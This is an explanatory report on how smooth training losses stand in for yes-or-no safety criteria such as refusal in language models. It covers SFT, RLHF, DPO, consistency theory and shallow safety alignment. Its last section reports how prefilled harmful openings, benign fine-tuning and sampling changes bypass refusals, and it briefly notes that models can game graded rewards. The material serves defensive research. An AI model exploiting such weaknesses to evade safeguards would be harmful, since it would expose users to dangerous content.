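# Smooth training losses as substitutes for yes-or-no safety criteria in language models

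## Why safety rules are trained through smooth losses

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a quantity that training minimises in place of the one its designers care about, usually because the latter is too hard to optimise. Safety training for language models relies heavily on such substitutes because its requirements tend to be yes-or-no. For example, a model either refuses to help with a poisoning or does not, and a filter either flags a threatening message or lets it through. In this report, a requirement of this kind is called the target criterion, and the smoother quantity that training works on is called the surrogate. The surrogate may be a log-probability, a difference between two scores or an average. Developers hope that optimising the surrogate will also improve performance on the criterion, and it often does, but the two can diverge.

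A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The computer draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine a model after its first training, gives this product in full.

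Every factor depends on the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, usually written together as θ. The model therefore has a probability distribution over answers to a harmful prompt, and its probability of refusing is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that count as refusals. That sum changes smoothly as θ changes, although each individual response either is a refusal or is not.

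### What gradient descent needs

The gradient of a loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter. Each derivative measures how fast the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and steps again. This works only if small changes to the parameters change the loss.

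The 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average over many examples is the error rate. Grosse's teaching notes, *Lecture 1, Part 3*, consider a classifier that adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds zero. Unless an example sits exactly on the boundary, a tiny change to one weight flips no predictions, so the number of errors stays the same and the derivative is zero. At the boundary the loss jumps, so it has no derivative there. Avoiding gradients doesn't help much. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a work on learning from people whose preferences differ, notes that minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

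A smooth loss can still do little to correct a bad mistake. Suppose a classifier turns a score z into a probability with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and gives a true "yes" example the score −5. The predicted probability of "yes" is then only about 0.0067. If the loss is the squared error, its derivative with respect to z is about −0.0066, so the example hardly affects training. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, has a derivative of about −0.993 at the same point. It also distinguishes between predictions that other losses score almost the same. The loss is 4.6 when the correct label is given a probability of 0.01, and 11.5 when it is given 0.00001.

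Those two predictions are equally wrong under the 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy is trainable because it varies with differences that don't change the 0-1 loss. For the same reason, a model's cross-entropy can improve while its error count stays the same or rises.

### SFT, RLHF and DPO

Three training methods account for most of the surrogates in safety work.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses, which for safety are typically refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the tokens of each response. Lambert describes this as the pretraining loss with the prompt tokens excluded. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the exact words of each example, not whether the model refuses.

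In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which assigns each response a score r, by assuming that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their scores. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that although a binary choice has no derivative, one can treat it as a random draw whose probability is differentiable. In a second stage, the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

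Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the logistic loss to the language model's own log-probabilities, measured relative to those of a frozen reference copy. Training widens the margin between the preferred response and the rejected one.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, identify the 0-1 ranking loss as the shared target of reward modelling and DPO. This loss is 1 whenever the model scores a pair in the wrong order. They prove that, for the kinds of functions neural networks compute, the standard surrogate losses give no meaningful guarantee about it. Even a perfect ranking would not ensure that a model follows most safety rules, because the model could score a refusal above a particular harmful answer and still generate a different harmful answer.

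### Where the surrogate enters

In SFT, DPO and harmful-text classifier training, the optimiser differentiates the loss directly, so a yes-or-no criterion needs a smooth replacement. Designers can choose how closely the replacement follows the original criterion. For example, *The Sign Estimator* replaces the jump in the 0-1 loss with the curve 2σ(λt) − 1, which approaches a step as λ grows, and varies λ during training. In that setting, the more common logistic loss would have reproduced the RLHF estimator that the method was meant to improve on.

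Reinforcement learning is different, because there the quantity of interest enters as a reward, a number attached to a finished response. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and R(x, y) for the reward. The expected reward on this prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

The parameters affect the probabilities and leave the reward of a given response alone, so the gradient of J is the sum of R(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x). The chain rule gives ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum back into an expectation:

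$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This is the policy-gradient identity, which Lambert derives in a more general form. To use it, a developer samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward. This doesn't require differentiating R, so R can come from a phrase match, a unit test or a person pressing one of two buttons.

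If the reward R is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, the expected reward J equals the probability of refusing. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the corresponding gradient for right and wrong answers, which is the gradient of the total probability of the acceptable answers. Sampling provides the smoothness that the 0-1 loss lacks.

Some safety researchers use yes-or-no criteria directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a fixed amount to the reward when the model refuses a harmful prompt and subtract it when the model refuses a harmless one. They report substantial gains in fewer than 200 training steps, using only labels that mark each prompt as harmful or harmless. Their reward also includes a graded helpfulness score, but only for harmless prompts. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a reward of 1 when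 a safety verifier accepts the response and 0 when it does not. *RSafe* (2025) even uses reinforcement learning to train a safety classifier, a standard case for differentiating a loss, with rewards for a correct verdict and for the required output format.

Grosse remarks that reinforcement learning can minimise the 0-1 loss directly but is far less efficient than gradient descent on a surrogate. One reason is that the gradient of the expected yes-or-no reward can be very small. If a model refuses a prompt with probability σ(z) and z is −5, the derivative of that reward with respect to z is about 0.0066, some 150 times smaller than that of the cross-entropy. Sampling also adds noise, which Lambert notes is worse when rewards are 0 or 1 than when they are close together.

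Several common algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, so if all of them earn the same reward, the update is zero. If a model refuses a certain harmful prompt 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses will contain no refusals and so produce no update. Many developers of reasoning models therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly discards safety-training prompts that the model already handles well, because the gradient signal vanishes there.

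A graded reward is the other remedy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, compares a binary reward to two plateaus separated by a cliff, and a graded reward to a slope. If eight failed attempts receive eight different scores, the model can learn from the differences. But the collection also warns that a model can increase a graded reward without improving at the task if the grade measures something other than the goal. It considers a binary reward adequate when a task really is pass-or-fail and the model already succeeds some of the time.

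Direct comparisons suggest that the choice between binary and graded rewards can matter little. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the help of tools, once with a reward for exact matches and once with a graded score for overlapping words. Average accuracy was 48.0 with the binary reward and 48.2 with the graded one. In *R3S* (2026), which trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in several languages, the binary reward did slightly better, at 47.4% against 46.8%. These are small models on tasks with checkable answers, and neither experiment concerns safety, where successes may be much rarer at the start of training. Still, they show that reinforcement learning does not require a graded reward. A developer who uses one may introduce a gap between the reward and the yes-or-no criterion that a binary reward would avoid. RLHF has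 two such gaps, because developers fit the reward model with a surrogate loss and then use its score in place of the human verdict.

A surrogate can also replace a constraint instead of the objective. Suppose safety training must not lower a model's general ability. Benchmark scores measure that ability, but they are often non-differentiable or take too much computation to evaluate at every step. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes two substitutions. It replaces the benchmarks with differentiable losses on a few small reference datasets, then replaces the requirement that these losses not rise with a linear condition, that each update be perpendicular to their gradients. The method removes the part of each safety update that violates this condition. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain over safety and general tests rose from 33.98%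 to 42.74%. The condition protects the reference losses only to first order, for small steps, and does not directly constrain the benchmark scores. A surrogate can also replace a search space. Searching for the worst possible prompt is far easier over continuous vectors inside the model than over strings of text, but the vectors found may not match any text a user could type.

### Two models, four harmful prompts

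In a hypothetical example, two models receive four harmful prompts that they ought to refuse. Model A refuses them with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, and model B refuses each with probability 0.60. For simplicity, the cross-entropy here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of refusing.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.237 | 0.511 |
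| Errors, if a refusal counts when its probability exceeds one half | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Share of single sampled responses that refuse | 84% | 60% |
| Lowest refusal probability on any prompt | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Expected number of prompts refused ten times out of ten | 2.7 | 0.02 |

Model A has less than half of B's cross-entropy loss, but at a threshold of one half it fails on a quarter of the prompts, while B makes no errors. Someone who used the loss in the first row to predict the errors in the second would pick the wrong model.

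Sampling responses reverses the ranking again. A refuses 84% of the time and B only 60%, so cross-entropy ranked them correctly. If users can try each prompt ten times and a single harmful answer counts as a failure, A passes on average on nearly three of the four prompts and B on almost none. But A, unlike B, complies more often than not on one prompt, which would rule it out under a criterion based on the worst prompt.

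So whether the surrogate misleads depends on how responses are drawn and counted. Statements such as "the model must refuse harmful requests" leave this open, so the target criterion has to specify it. The one-half rule suits a classifier, which has one output and a threshold. It fits a chat model less well, even one that always takes the most probable next token, because such a model follows a single path that can end in compliance although refusals, in all their wordings, together hold more than half of the probability. Reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward also maximises only one of several versions of the criterion, the refusal rate over single samples (the third row).

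### Faults that are not surrogate gaps

A model can score well in training and still break the rule for reasons unrelated to smooth losses. The written rule may be wrong. *AlphaAlign* detects refusals by comparing the model's final answer with a list of phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". It doesn't reward a refusal in unusual words, and an answer that matches a listed phrase and then helps anyway could count as a refusal. The data may also be wrong. *AlphaAlign* takes each prompt's label as given, so if an annotator has marked a harmful request as harmless, the reward pushes the model towards answering it. *R3S* counts two kinds of such errors in its own binary reward, false negatives (correct outputs that earn nothing) and false positives (incorrect outputs that earn something).

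None of these is a surrogate gap, because the quantity used in training is already a yes-or-no verdict. A surrogate gap consists of the errors, as judged by the written criterion, that training leaves in place or adds because it minimises something else. An optimiser that eliminated all errors under that criterion on the labelled data would close the gap there. Any harm that remained on those prompts would come from the criterion or the labels, and fixing it would mean rewriting the criterion or correcting the labels.

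## When a low surrogate loss guarantees few errors

Under ideal conditions, a developer who minimises a suitable surrogate also minimises the number of errors. Statisticians call this property consistency. As the surrogate's excess loss (the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable one) goes to zero, so does the excess error under the yes-or-no criterion. The classical theorems allow the predictor to be any function. Neural networks trained on preferences are more restricted, and two works from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about them.

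### The classical result

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether messages are harmful, and annotators sometimes disagree. Write η for the probability that an annotator labels a given message harmful. The best possible rule predicts whichever label is more likely, and even this rule errs with probability min(η, 1 − η). The classifier gives the message a score f and predicts "harmful" if f is positive. Its expected logistic loss is

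$$\eta \log(1+e^{-f}) + (1-\eta)\log(1+e^{f}).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = log(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of the label, which are positive exactly when η exceeds one half. A classifier with the lowest possible logistic loss therefore makes the best possible decision on every message.

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so a useful guarantee has to cover near misses. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, proved one, of a type known as a calibration inequality. For logistic loss it reads

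$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{excess loss}},$$

and it holds for any predictor and any distribution of data.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, found the tightest inequality of this kind for every non-negative surrogate. They also showed that a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative. One of their examples fails this test. It equals e^(−2z) when the score z for the correct label is negative and e^(−z) when it is positive, so it falls steadily but has a kink at zero. If 60% of annotators call a message harmful, the score that minimises this loss is exactly zero, so even perfect training leaves the decision to a tie-break.

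Logistic loss passes the test, but the square root makes its guarantee weak. With an excess loss of 0.02, accuracy can still be 20 points below the best possible, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one point requires an excess loss of no more than 0.00005. An example shows that this bound can hardly be improved. Suppose 60% of annotators would call each message harmful, but the classifier gives every message a score just below zero and so labels it harmless. The classifier agrees with the annotators 40% of the time, when 60% is possible, yet its loss is 0.693, only about 0.02 above the minimum of 0.673.

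The lost accuracy in this example comes from messages on which annotators split almost evenly. Bartlett and colleagues prove tighter bounds for data in which such messages are rare. If at least 90% of annotators agree on every message, a wrong decision adds at least 0.37 to the loss on that message, so an average excess loss of 0.02 can lower accuracy by only about 4 points. Annotators probably agree more about flagrant requests than about borderline ones, so a low loss is likely to be better evidence that the model makes few errors on the flagrant ones.

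The bounds for other surrogates have no square root. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), the excess error is at most the excess loss. However, Zhang points out that a classifier trained with this loss gives similar scores to messages with very different values of η, so the scores don't measure confidence.

### The version for preferences

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical result to DPO. Here η is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second. The yes-or-no criterion is contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often training has increased the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's, compared with the reference model. An unchanged ratio counts as half a success.

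They show that the lost preference accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess DPO loss, the same bound as for classification, and they present it as a standard consequence of the earlier theory. To prove it, let q be the model's predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response. A wrong decision lowers accuracy by |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η − q| because q and η then lie on opposite sides of one half. The excess logistic loss on the pair is the relative entropy between η and q, which is at least 2(η − q)². These two inequalities give the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it.

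A pair can meet the criterion even when the model still favors the harmful answer. Suppose the reference model gives a particular refusal a probability of 2% and a harmful answer 20%, and training changes these to 1% and 5%. The pair counts as a success because the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. Yet the refusal has become less likely (an instance of likelihood displacement), and the harmful answer is still five times as probable. Wills and colleagues therefore do not treat contextual preference accuracy as a measure of the quality of what a model generates.

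### A negative theorem for restricted models

The inequality holds for any predictor, including a neural network, but it measures excess relative to the best function of any kind, which the network may be unable to approximate closely. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) note that the consistency results of Zhang and of Bartlett and colleagues assume a set of classifiers rich enough to contain an optimal one.

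Otherwise, minimising the surrogate can leave more errors than necessary. For example, a classifier whose score is w times a single feature might have to recognise three harmful messages with features 1, 1 and −10. A positive w gets the first two right, and a negative w gets only the third. But the logistic loss is lowest at about w = −0.21, because a mistake on the third message, whose feature is much larger in magnitude, adds much more loss. Minimising the loss therefore leaves two errors, when a positive w would leave one.

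Mohri and Zhong therefore compare a model with the best member of its own class. They look for a function Γ such that the excess ranking error is at most Γ(excess loss) for every scorer in the class and every distribution of data. For the guarantee to be useful, Γ has to shrink towards zero as the excess loss does. Their theorem states that Γ is at least 1 everywhere if the class meets three conditions:

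- It contains the scorer that gives every response a score of zero.
- For any pair of responses, some scorer in the class ranks them correctly.
- For any ε > 0, however small, there is a pair of responses whose scores no scorer in the class separates by ε or more.

Such a bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. The third condition is a weak form of equicontinuity. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy it because the models compute continuous functions and so give near-synonyms nearly equal scores.

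The proof uses data consisting of a single pair of responses whose scores no scorer in the class can separate by more than ε = 0.001, with annotators always preferring the second response. Some scorer in the class ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest achievable error is 0. The zero scorer produces a tie, which by convention counts as a preference for the first response, so its error is 1. Its loss is log 2, or 0.6931, and the loss of any scorer in the class is at least log(1 + e^(−0.001)), or 0.6926. The zero scorer therefore has an excess loss of at most 0.0005 but the largest possible excess error, and a smaller ε can make the excess loss arbitrarily small.

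This doesn't contradict the inequality of Wills and colleagues, because their benchmark is the best unrestricted predictor. Such a predictor could drive the loss on this pair to zero, so the zero scorer has an excess loss of 0.693. Their inequality then limits the lost accuracy to 1.18, but accuracy can't fall by more than 1, so their result also correctly gives no assurance about the pair.

### How far the theorem reaches

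The proof works without the convention about ties, because the class also contains a scorer that ranks the pair in the wrong order, necessarily by less than ε. This scorer's loss exceeds the best in the class by at most ε, and its ranking is an error however one scores ties.

A more important limit is that the theorem concerns excess loss, not the loss itself. Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but this can be true only of the excess loss. The logistic loss is at least log 2 on every pair that the model ranks differently from its label, so the share of misranked pairs is at most the average loss divided by log 2. An average loss of 0.035 leaves at most about 5% of pairs misranked, whatever the model class. Developers can measure the loss directly, but the excess loss depends on an optimum that they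 usually don't know.

This simpler guarantee is useful only if the labels are nearly noiseless. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair, no model can bring the average loss below 0.673, and dividing that by log 2 gives an upper limit of 97% on the error rate.

The theorem's bound also allows for the worst-case data distribution. For a given dataset, the guarantee depends on how far the model class can separate the pairs that occur in it. Suppose the labels are noiseless and the class can separate every pair in the right direction by at least 0.1. Then the loss on each misranked pair is at least 0.049 above the best achievable for that pair. If the average excess over these best losses is 0.001, at most about 2% of pairs are misranked. The guarantee disappears only as the achievable separation goes to zero.

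For language models it may not go to zero, because the vocabulary is finite and a limit on response length leaves finitely many pairs. Mohri and Zhong prove that driving the DPO loss to zero produces a perfect ranking when there are finitely many pairs, the labels are consistent and noiseless, and training can freely scale up the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). They describe language models as having unbounded logits of this kind. But a class that can rank a pair correctly and multiply its scores by any positive number can separate that pair by any amount, which violates the third condition of the negative theorem. The negative theorem therefore applies to models whose scores cannot grow freely, for instance because developers clip them or train only a small set of added parameters.

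### Requiring a margin

The problem in the one-pair proof is that right and wrong rankings have almost the same loss. Requiring a margin between the scores makes the difference larger. If every scorer had to separate every pair by at least γ, the plain logistic loss of a misranked noiseless pair would exceed the best achievable loss by at least γ. The excess ranking error would then be at most the excess loss divided by γ. With a margin of 0.7, an excess loss of 0.007 would guarantee an excess ranking error of at most one percentage point. Under the square-root inequality, the same guarantee requires an excess loss of at most 0.00005.

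No continuous model can meet this requirement if the right ranking depends on the prompt. As one prompt changes gradually into another with the opposite preference, the score difference must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore move the margin into the loss, which becomes −log σ(u − γ), where u is the score difference in favour of the preferred response. Their bound for this version includes an extra term for the class's inability to reach the margin. On a pair that no scorer can separate, that term is close to 1, so the bound still gives no useful guarantee, but it now shows that the unreachable margin is the reason.

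Adding a margin does not tighten the bound for a model that is already trained. The bound on the ranking error is the shifted loss divided by its value at a tie. For pairs ranked correctly by a score difference of 2, the bound is 0.18 without a margin and 0.22 with a margin of 0.7. Any benefit must come from training, where the margin keeps pushing scores apart after the ranking is correct.

A fixed margin makes the model learn a difference even between responses that mean the same thing, such as refusals that begin "Sorry, I can't help" and "I'm sorry, I can't help". *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proposed letting the model abstain from ranking such pairs. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), the method in the 2026 work, instead makes the margin proportional to the distance in meaning between the responses, measured by a separate model that converts texts into vectors.

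Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a related method that uses a fixed margin and no reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured the share of test pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct in meaning | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
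| Similar in meaning | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

A second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced the same order, with gaps of 1 to 2.5 points. An automatic judge preferred that model's SA-DPO responses to its DPO responses on 58.5% of 200 prompts. The gains are consistent, but SimPO differs from SA-DPO in more than its fixed margin, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the margin. None of these tests measured refusals.

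Another of their experiments weakens their explanation. After training on 100 pairs of near-identical responses, the loss was 0.17 for DPO and 0.003 for SA-DPO, but the final score gap was about 1.70 for DPO and 6.32 for SA-DPO. SA-DPO therefore separated the synonyms further. They nevertheless conclude that DPO creates preferences between synonyms to satisfy a margin, while SA-DPO relaxes that requirement. Standard DPO has no margin term to relax, and adding one can only raise the loss at a given gap.

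Distance in meaning may also be a poor guide for safety training, because two sets of instructions that differ only in a dose or a "not" could be close together even though one is safe and the other lethal. SA-DPO would set the smallest margin for such a pair.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

If the preferences don't fit the form of the model, neither a larger model nor a margin helps. Reward models and DPO both assume the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts preferences from score differences. For any three responses A, B and C, the score differences A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A sum to zero. If the assumption holds, the log-odds of the annotators' preferences between the same pairs must also sum to zero. Wills and colleagues define triangle-curl as the average squared value of this log-odds sum over random triples of responses, and prove that it is zero exactly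 when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Safety judgements could easily violate the condition. Suppose response A refuses, B gives a little risky help and C gives more. Annotators who overlook small differences in risk may prefer B to A and C to B because each is more helpful. Between A and C the difference in risk is obvious, so they choose A. If each of these preferences has 90% support and the three pairs are equally common, a predictor that judged each pair separately would be right 90% of the time. Any ranking by a single score must go against the majority on at least one pair, so it can be right at most 63% of the time. Minimising the logistic loss does even worse, because it gives all three responses the same score, which amounts to guessing.

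Milder violations need not cause any wrong decisions. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. These preferences give a consistent order, but scores that fitted the first two would imply 69% for the third. The best-fitting scores predict about 57%, 57% and 63%. All three decisions are correct, although the loss stays above the minimum it would reach if the predictions matched all three percentages.

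Writing I for the triangle-curl, Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest excess loss any single-score model in a given class can reach satisfies

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\, I \;\le\; \text{lowest excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\,C + \frac{1}{24}\, I.$$

The term C measures how badly the class approximates the best single score, and it shrinks as the network grows. The triangle-curl depends only on the preferences, so a larger network does not reduce it. The lower bound assumes that all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, the two multiples of I differ by a factor of 25, so the size of the floor is uncertain even when the curl is known. The floor applies to the loss, not to the number of wrong decisions, as the 60% example shows.

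These results about curl require finite log-odds, so they exclude noiseless preferences, which Mohri and Zhong use in their one-pair proof. Mohri and Zhong assume that a single score is adequate and show that a class of scorers may be unable to separate some pair, whereas Wills and colleagues show that a single score may be inadequate even when the class grows without limit.

Researchers only partly know how often real preferences have this problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, attributes cycles in human preferences to different features dominating different comparisons, and adds that annotators also differ from one another. Language models increasingly supply training labels, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) directly tests their preferences. If choices came from one ranking plus random noise, a model that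 chose A over B and B over C at least half the time would have to choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The study found significant violations in every combination of model and dataset, even after controlling for effects such as the order of presentation. The 60% example would pass this test, so milder departures from a single score may be even more common.

A triangle-curl of zero would not show that the scores are right either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who notice only some of the differences between two responses. If they all consistently prefer concise answers, a single score can represent their choices perfectly and still reverse the ranking they would reach on reflection.

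Some researchers do not use a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a preference model that assigns each response a vector and compares the vectors in pairs, so that preferences can form cycles. This removes the error in predicting preferences but does not determine which response the language model should give, since each response in a cycle loses to another. One proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, treats that choice as a game between two players.

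## Training refusals by predicting their words

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful prompts paired with written refusals. The target criterion is that no harmful content appears anywhere in the response, and the surrogate loss is the summed cross-entropy of a reference refusal. A model can learn to predict that refusal about as well as possible while changing little except how its responses begin.

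### The loss, token by token

Write x for the harmful prompt and r₁, …, r_T for the tokens of the reference refusal. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}),$$

where r_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. Every term after the first takes for granted that the response has been a refusal so far. No term depends on what the model would write after a harmful opening.

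The positions also differ in how much there is to learn. Let q_t be the distribution of the next token across all reference refusals that share the same beginning. The expected loss at position t is the entropy of q_t plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q_t and the model's distribution, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The entropy comes from variation in wording that no model can predict, so only the divergence adds to the excess loss.

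Suppose every reference refusal has 100 tokens and opens with the two tokens "I cannot". Before safety training, the model opens this way 1% of the time, but when it does, it continues just as the reference refusals do. The loss on the opening is then 4.6, the negative natural logarithm of 0.01. The loss on the other 98 tokens might average 0.7 each, about 69 in total, but all of that is entropy, which training cannot reduce. All the excess loss is in the first two tokens, and training can remove it by changing only the model's predictions for those two.

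The loss doesn't depend on what a model does after an opening that isn't a refusal. Suppose models C and D both open with a refusal 99% of the time and continue it identically, so their losses are equal. After any other opening, C always gives a harmful answer, while D switches to a refusal 95% of the time before writing anything harmful. C therefore fails on 1% of responses and D on 0.05%. If something prevents both models from opening with a refusal, C fails every time and D fails 5% of the time.

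### Where safety training changes a model

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that real models resemble C, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, ICLR 2025). They compared safety-trained chat models with their base models, which had only been pretrained, on 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 as the grader.

The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When its responses were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal tends to follow such words, so safety training needs to teach little more than the opening words. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses with either "I cannot" or "I apologize".

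To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues used another model to write a harmful answer to each instruction. They gave the chat model and the base model the same prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, then computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

at each position k. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. As the harmful opening supplied to the chat models grew longer, their rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

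A further experiment tested more directly how much refusals depend on the first few tokens of a response. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. For example, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its harmful response rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a loss that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. The rate then rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7).

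These are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. Some newer training methods produce a different pattern. *SAVeR²*, which trains a reasoning model, reports high divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and answer on safety prompts, and low divergence on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before replying, which spreads the divergence over the whole assessment.

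But divergence measures only how far a model has moved from its base model, and as Qi and colleagues point out, it can move towards either safer or more harmful text. One measure that does show direction is the drop in the log-probability of each token of a known harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used it to show that a staged form of DPO suppressed harmful text at positions 20 to 100 more strongly than standard DPO did.

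### Training on responses that recover

If the loss has no terms for harmful openings, a developer can add them. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

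In half of the cases k was zero, which gives ordinary refusal training. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100, and the resulting text is incoherent because it breaks off a harmful answer to refuse. Human annotators would hardly ever write such text. The second term, with weight 0.8, kept the model close to its original answers y′ to harmless instructions x′.

Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples had a large effect:

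| Harmful tokens already in the response | Harmful continuations before | Harmful continuations after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks that it did not directly include. The rate of harmful responses fell from 54.9% to 11.3% under unusual sampling settings, and from 36.5% to 18.4% with automatically optimised prompts. The model's win rate on a general instruction benchmark fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its other abilities changed little. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

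The gain could have come from the additional safety data rather than the harmful beginnings. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training the same chat model on the same safety data, once with ordinary refusals and once with refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens. In tests where the response began with 25 to 100 harmful tokens, the first model continued harmfully 75% to 84% of the time and the second 4% to 21%.

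The second model did worse when harmful text appeared partway through a response that had begun as a refusal, failing 18% to 34% of the time. Lyu and colleagues trained a third version to recover at such points. It failed only 3% to 6% of the time there, and did about as well as the second when the harmful text came first. Recovery training thus works best in the contexts that its examples cover. Both versions also failed more often as harmful text at the start of a response grew beyond the 50 tokens used in training.

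A response may break the rule even if the model recovers successfully. If the response includes forty tokens of usable instructions before the model stops, it already contains harmful content, and recovery training limits how much more follows.

### Why the learning stays near the start

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to missing data. People do not write refusals that begin with harmful answers, so SFT data contains none. In RLHF the model generates its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that the reward could penalise. Preference data may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals* found that the features distinguishing a preferred response are often concentrated in its early tokens.

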